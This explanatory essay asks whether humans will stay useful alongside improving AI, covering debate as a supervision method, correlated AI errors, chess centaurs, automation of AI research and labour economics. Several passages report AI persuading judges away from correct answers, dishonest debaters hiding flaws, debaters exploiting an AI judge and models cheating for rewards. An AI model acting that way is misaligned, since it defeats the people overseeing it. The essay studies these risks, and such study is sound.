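Debate could fail if the judge sides with the better talker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and were paid to research them. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale.

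AI also raised donations for Save the Children more than three times as effectively as professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to have come largely from supplying so much information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Coaching the debaters narrowed the gap slightly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

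A person who argues against an unrestricted AI in writing will therefore probably be less persuasive, whichever of them is right. This suggests that people should act as judges rather than opponents, and that designers should limit how much the AI can write. The limits in this experiment cut the AI's effect on opinions from about 14 points to about 10.

The policy questions had no correct answers, so the experiment doesn't show that AI can win an argument when it is wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' study, however, a single AI adviser talked judges out of correct answers about half the time. Judges with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 23% of all sessions with the single adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

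Defenders of debate reply that both sides are equally persuasive, and that the honest side has an easier job because the facts support it. Khan and colleagues' results fit this, since judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But the honest side still has to find the flaw in its opponent's argument. If a dishonest debater produces a 500-step proof with a mistake in one step, its opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to locate the mistake, and the judge then has to weigh a detailed argument against a bare denial.

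Training could make this better or worse. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which AI debaters learned to exploit the weaknesses of an AI judge. They cite another in which training through debate made models less likely to cheat for rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a comparison of four ways to supervise AI, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. All four methods worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

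### Why not let AI systems check each other?

AI judges are faster and cheaper than people, and they may also be more accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for real people.

Carro and colleagues found that debate helped some AI judges but not others. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. Even at 79%, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 21 points more accurate than the human judges were after their debates. The comparison is unfair to the people, because the researchers made sure about half of them started with a false belief, and the models may have learned the facts in training. The paper's title is about who improved, but the judges who improved most weren't the most accurate.

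A better reason to involve people is that AI models tend to share errors. In the two studies that compared AI models with people, the models' mistakes were more like each other's than like people's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

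Shared errors can make a good checker worse than a mediocre one. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and a second AI normally misses one mistake in five. If their errors are unrelated, 2% of cases end in an undetected mistake. If the second AI can't detect half of the first one's mistakes because it would make them too, the figure rises to 6%. A person who misses two mistakes in five but doesn't share the first AI's blind spots would let mistakes through in 4% of cases. But if she misses seven in ten, because she is out of practice or trusts the AI too much, the figure is 7%, and the second AI is the better choice.

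Using different AI models helps somewhat. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven AI judges, told some of them to hold a true belief and others a false one, and let them discuss each debate. In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64% but did not improve the others'. The mixed judges also had different invented backgrounds, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

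Further discussion did little to improve the human judges' accuracy. After reading a debate, some judges discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy stayed at about 62% or 63%. Others discussed it with two AI models that took opposite sides, and their accuracy went from 54% to 57%, which could easily be chance. Pooling the judges' individual answers, with more weight given to the more confident ones, worked better. The groups' pooled accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Pooling took no extra time, because each judge had already recorded an answer before any discussion.

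## Will the human contribution last as AI improves?

A person helps an AI system only by catching mistakes it would leave uncorrected or supplying information it lacks. Such mistakes and gaps become rarer as the AI improves. In the pumpkin example, halving the AI's typical error cut the best weight to give the farmer's guess from 14% to about 1%. Licklider expected the partnership he proposed between people and computers to last only until machines did most of the thinking alone. People who hold the machines-alone view today agree with him, and they don't think brain implants would change the outcome.

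### The cyborg horse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year the Model T Ford went on sale. An engineer could in principle build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, but the racing car would come first, presumably because its designer doesn't have to make the engine work with a horse's bones and nerves. A twenty-year head start on the horse wouldn't have helped. Yudkowsky and Soares add that half-understood findings about how the brain stores knowledge might help AI researchers sooner than people with implants.

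If a person merged with an AI, the AI would still be doing the work, even if she sped up whenever it did. A supporter of merging could object that she would be joined to the AI and no longer racing it, but sharing its speed wouldn't mean she contributed to it.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, makes a similar point in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023). He thinks the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with general AI for a few weeks or months at most. Researchers would keep improving the AI while the brain stayed much the same, so the combination would soon effectively be an AI system. By Kurzweil's dates, people would have to keep up for about sixteen years before the full merger.

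The pseudonymous blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, explains why the advantage would run out. An implant makes a person better by some fixed factor, and once the AI has improved by the same factor, the gain is gone. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, offers one measure of how fast that might happen. It estimates the longest task, in skilled human working time, that AI can complete half the time. According to Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. If AI improved at that rate in every respect, an implant that made someone k times better would keep her level for

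7 × log₂(k) months.

Exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed gain. Someone who became twice as good would have seven months before AI caught up, and someone who became ten times as good would have just under two years. These figures are only illustrative, because task length isn't the same as intelligence.

Writing in The Conversation, the roboticist Michael Milford asks what the brain would contribute once it had a working connection to AI. He imagines an airport guard whose implant scans thousands of faces and alerts her to possible threats. At first she might be useful, because a tiny change in someone's appearance can make the software mistake a person for a bicycle. As the software improves, there is less reason to include her. Milford says technology is developing a million times as fast as the brain.

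Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the cost of keeping a slow part. If AI does a share p of a job s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s].

Suppose a programmer spends 80 minutes writing code and a colleague spends 20 minutes reviewing it. If AI writes the code ten times faster, the job takes 28 minutes instead of 100, and review accounts for 20 of them. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't get the total below 20 minutes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review is now the constraint at Anthropic.

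A company in that position has a reason to drop the reviewer even if she still catches mistakes. Nielsen (2025), in *When Humans Add Negative Value*, imagines an AI that answers instantly, almost for free, and is right 95% of the time. Adding a person raises that to 96% but takes half an hour of expensive labour. He expects most businesses to settle for 95%. A shop deciding how many umbrellas to order probably would, though a hospital might want the extra accuracy.

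Yudkowsky, Soares and Shulman all see some value in enhancing people. Smarter people might make better decisions in the years before AI overtakes them, for example about how to make it safe. But Shulman notes that differences in ability depend a lot on early brain development, which makes large gains difficult in adults. Genetic changes would take decades to have an effect.

### Two amateurs and three computers

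Chess has the longest record of people and machines working together after machines became the stronger players. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both men could consult a chess program. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had just beaten Topalov 4–0 in an ordinary rapid match. Kasparov wrote in the New York Review of Books in 2010 that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

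In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mix of people and computers. About 50 teams entered the qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Grandmasters joined for the main event, as did two Hydra machines, supercomputers built for chess. Both Hydras went out before the quarter-finals, which ChessBase called a shocker in *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

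The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster, who had a strong colleague and computers of his own, by 2.5 to 1.5. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that some of their opponents had ratings 1,000 points above theirs. Chess ratings predict a player's average score per game with the formula

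expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where d is the opponent's lead in rating points. At a gap of 1,000 points the expected score is about 0.3%, so without computers the amateurs could have expected roughly a hundredth of a point from four games. Many people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping them, which he denied.

Cramton and Stephen described their method in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, using their own experience or the programs' consensus. Each man analysed different lines, and together they compared the programs' evaluations of the best ones. They had studied how each program evaluated different kinds of position, and they knew that programs tended to miss consequences many moves ahead. Stephen had also tested the opening of the decisive game in hundreds of games between chess programs.

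According to their own notes, the pair overruled the computer at least once, although Nielsen claims they played whatever it recommended. On move 23 of the decisive game, nearly every program ranked a pawn move first, but they moved their queen to force their opponent's queen to a worse square.

Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse process. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM called this "Kasparov's Law" and was sure that it held "in all fields of human-machine cooperation". One tournament with a four-game final is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The winners were also weak only at unaided chess, and were experts at using chess programs, which was the skill the tournament tested.

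### When the programs got better

Two years later, computers were already doing better by themselves. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 participants in the stage before the freestyle final, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It finished sixth in the final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an expert on the French Defence. Rajlich had written one of the strongest chess programs of the day, so he was not a typical human partner.

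People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow computers. Edwards (2023) gives examples from his own games in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In one position, a book recommended a move that the programs of the time also rated highly because it won a pawn, but the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the programs to calculate.

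Edwards then won the 32nd world championship, but with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. In a 1996 tournament he had finished nine ahead. He blames the new programs based on neural networks. In about two years, they had made winning so difficult that strong tournaments now regularly end without a win. In one game he spent 37 moves luring a pawn forward two squares at most. He then abandoned the plan because the next stage would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which allows the opponent to claim a draw.

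People may still help computers a little in correspondence chess. *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests with low confidence that people help by telling the computer which lines to analyse. The shortage of wins doesn't prove that they add nothing, because if perfect play leads to a draw, even a helpful person can't improve on a nearly perfect machine. But if people can't improve the result, their help isn't worth much.

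*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports the writer Gwern Branwen's 2018 prediction that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years before the person became a liability. The combination lasted longer in correspondence chess, where people were playing with computers by 1998 and Edwards could still outplay the programs until about 2021, some 23 years later. If medicine followed the same timetable from GPT-4's release in 2023, doctors would stop adding anything to AI's diagnoses around 2046.

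### Is chess a fair comparison?

One reader replied to Gwern that chess is too unlike most human activities to support such a prediction, because its rules are fixed, its options are limited and both players can see everything. Gwern answered that, if so, people shouldn't have used chess to argue for partnership either. He is right that the 2005 tournament and the later decline are the same kind of evidence, and anyone who relies on one should accept the other.

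Medicine still differs from chess in two important ways. Someone may know a decisive fact that the computer lacks, as the patient with the parrot did, while nobody watching a chess game does. A chess program can also play millions of games against itself and learn from every result, but a hospital can't test a treatment on a million copies of one patient. These differences suggest that people will remain useful for longer in medicine than they did in chess.

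Hidden information protects the human contribution less than it seems to, though. Kasparov contrasted chess with poker, where players can't see each other's cards and have to judge bluffs, but he noted that computers were improving there too, and computers have since beaten leading professionals. Chess players who overrule the computer also soon find out whether they were right. Feedback is often poor in open-ended work, so people could be worse at correcting machines there than they were in chess.

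Chess also has an aim that nobody disputes. A computer doesn't have to ask whether its owner would rather lose gracefully to her nephew.

### Uneven abilities

Margondai and colleagues answer the machines-alone view by arguing that AI has overtaken experts on some tasks but remains far behind on others. In one comparison they cite, AI systems scored about four times as high as human experts on research tasks with a two-hour limit, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high. Robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks.

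Reliability over long tasks may keep people involved for some time. Margondai and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Toby Ord showing that METR's data fit a model of exponential decay, in which AI has a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of a task. If an AI completes half of all tasks of length h, its chance of completing one of length t is then

0.5^(t/h).

METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). If 16 hours were the exact figure, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. A company that needs 99% reliability on a day's work would still need a person or another system to notice when the model went wrong.

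But the human advantages keep shrinking. Margondai and colleagues count solving unfamiliar puzzles among the more durable ones, citing AI scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. AI has since improved rapidly on ARC-AGI-3, the next test in the series. They acknowledge that some of the gaps they describe narrowed or closed while they were writing. When AI has matched or overtaken experts on a task, it has typically done so within a year or two of being well below them.

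A person can keep an advantage in one part of a job and lose the rest to AI. For example, a plumber may remain the only one who can reach behind a boiler long after AI has become better at working out what is wrong with it. She would still have work, but AI would do the reasoning.

### Inside the AI companies

AI research shows how quickly the human share of demanding work can change. In September 2026 Anthropic published measurements of how much of its research and development its AI model, Claude, does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the measured work ran without people.

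The index draws on about 15,000 tasks from Anthropic's internal records for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. A straight line through the two published figures would reach 100% in early 2028, but the remaining tasks are probably harder to hand over to AI.

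OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, show people intervening often. In September 2026, the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

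People might keep the role of choosing what to try next, which researchers often call taste. Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next research step with those its staff had made. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news. A person whose choice is better in up to 36% of cases can still add a lot if someone can identify those cases.

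Supervision of AI agents at Anthropic is already mostly automatic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person. Those may be the right 50 to check, but people depend on the software to choose them.

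### Would anyone still pay for human work?

Economists' standard reason to expect that people will keep working even if AI is better at everything is comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. He has the comparative advantage in typing because he gives up less by doing it. AI systems have limited computing power, so using it for one task also means giving up another. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a version in which people are to AI as ants are to people, and trading with people might still be worthwhile for AI.

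In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, works out what would happen to wages if AI could eventually do all valuable work and computing power kept growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live entertainment. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, but only if bottleneck work grows with it.

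He concludes that AI will eventually take part in all bottleneck work, despite comparative advantage. For example, a bakery might use machines to bake and people to deliver. If the machines double their output every year and the number of drivers stays the same, bread piles up until machines start delivering too. People could still drive, but they would no longer be necessary. Some supplementary work might remain entirely human because automating it would waste computing power.

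In either case, nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same work. If the computing needed to replace an accountant for a day costs $20, she can't earn more than $20 a day. Labour's share of all income could then be no larger than

human computing ÷ (machine computing + human computing),

where human computing is the amount that machines would need to replace everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. If replacing a person takes as much computing as her brain does, replacing eight billion people would take between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27. Machines would reach that level after 16 to 23 doublings. At one doubling every two years, that would take 33 to 46 years, and labour could then receive at most half of all income. By 2100 its share would be tiny.

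A small share of a huge economy might still provide a good living. Restrepo argues that total wages wouldn't fall below their level before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce as much as before. But the zone would need land and energy, which AI companies would also want, and higher total wages wouldn't protect every worker. Horses could still pull carts after 1908, but most horses' work was soon worth less than the feed they needed.

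Influence is even less secure than wages. Restrepo notes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in his model it would be barely affected. Workers lose one of their main sources of influence when stopping work would do so little damage. Full employment is also compatible with the machines-alone view, since people could have jobs such as serving drinks while machines make the decisions.

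### Who decides, and who answers for it?

The most durable reason for a human role is that people have a right to make some decisions however accurate their judgment is. A patient may refuse an operation that every doctor recommends, because it is her body. An AI that could predict her recovery perfectly would have no better claim to decide for her. Similarly, voters don't have to prove that they understand economics. If people keep the right to set aims on these grounds, better AI won't automatically remove it.

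Nielsen also distinguishes deciding which task to do from judging how to do it. He expects human judgment about methods to lose value quickly, but expects human decisions about which tasks to do to stay valuable, at least for now. Margondai and colleagues similarly separate choosing goals from checking results. People can lose the skill of checking if they stop practising. Knowing what they want is harder to lose, though a persuasive AI could change what they want.

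Keeping people in charge leads to more mistakes if the AI is more accurate, as it was in the knee study. Society might accept those mistakes so that patients have someone to hold responsible. People would then keep their role because of their authority rather than because their abilities complement the AI's.

Human authority can also become a formality. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Ben Green of 41 government policies that required people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly couldn't provide this oversight, so the policies gave false reassurance. In a mammography experiment, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they saw wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Someone who signed off on a decision in that position would be responsible for it without having much control over it.

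Philosophers have proposed a stricter standard, "meaningful human control", which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its results be traceable to people who properly understand the system. As a practical test, Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's work and counting how many the supervisors catch. If a supervisor catches two out of fifty, her employer needs to retrain her, give her more time, or stop describing her role as supervision.

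Competition could also weaken human authority. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks it is living through a scenario in which people still set the direction, while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each person would then direct the work of 100 to 1,000 people. A company that skipped human approval would move faster, and more careful rivals might feel they had to skip it too. Laws could prevent this within a country, just as limits on driving hours stop lorry drivers from competing by going without rest. Preventing it between countries would require an agreement that each side could verify.

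Merging would make accountability harder to preserve. To determine whether a surgeon ignored a warning, a court needs to establish what the machine showed her and what she decided. If she and the machine had become one reasoner, she would have made no separate decision for the court to examine.
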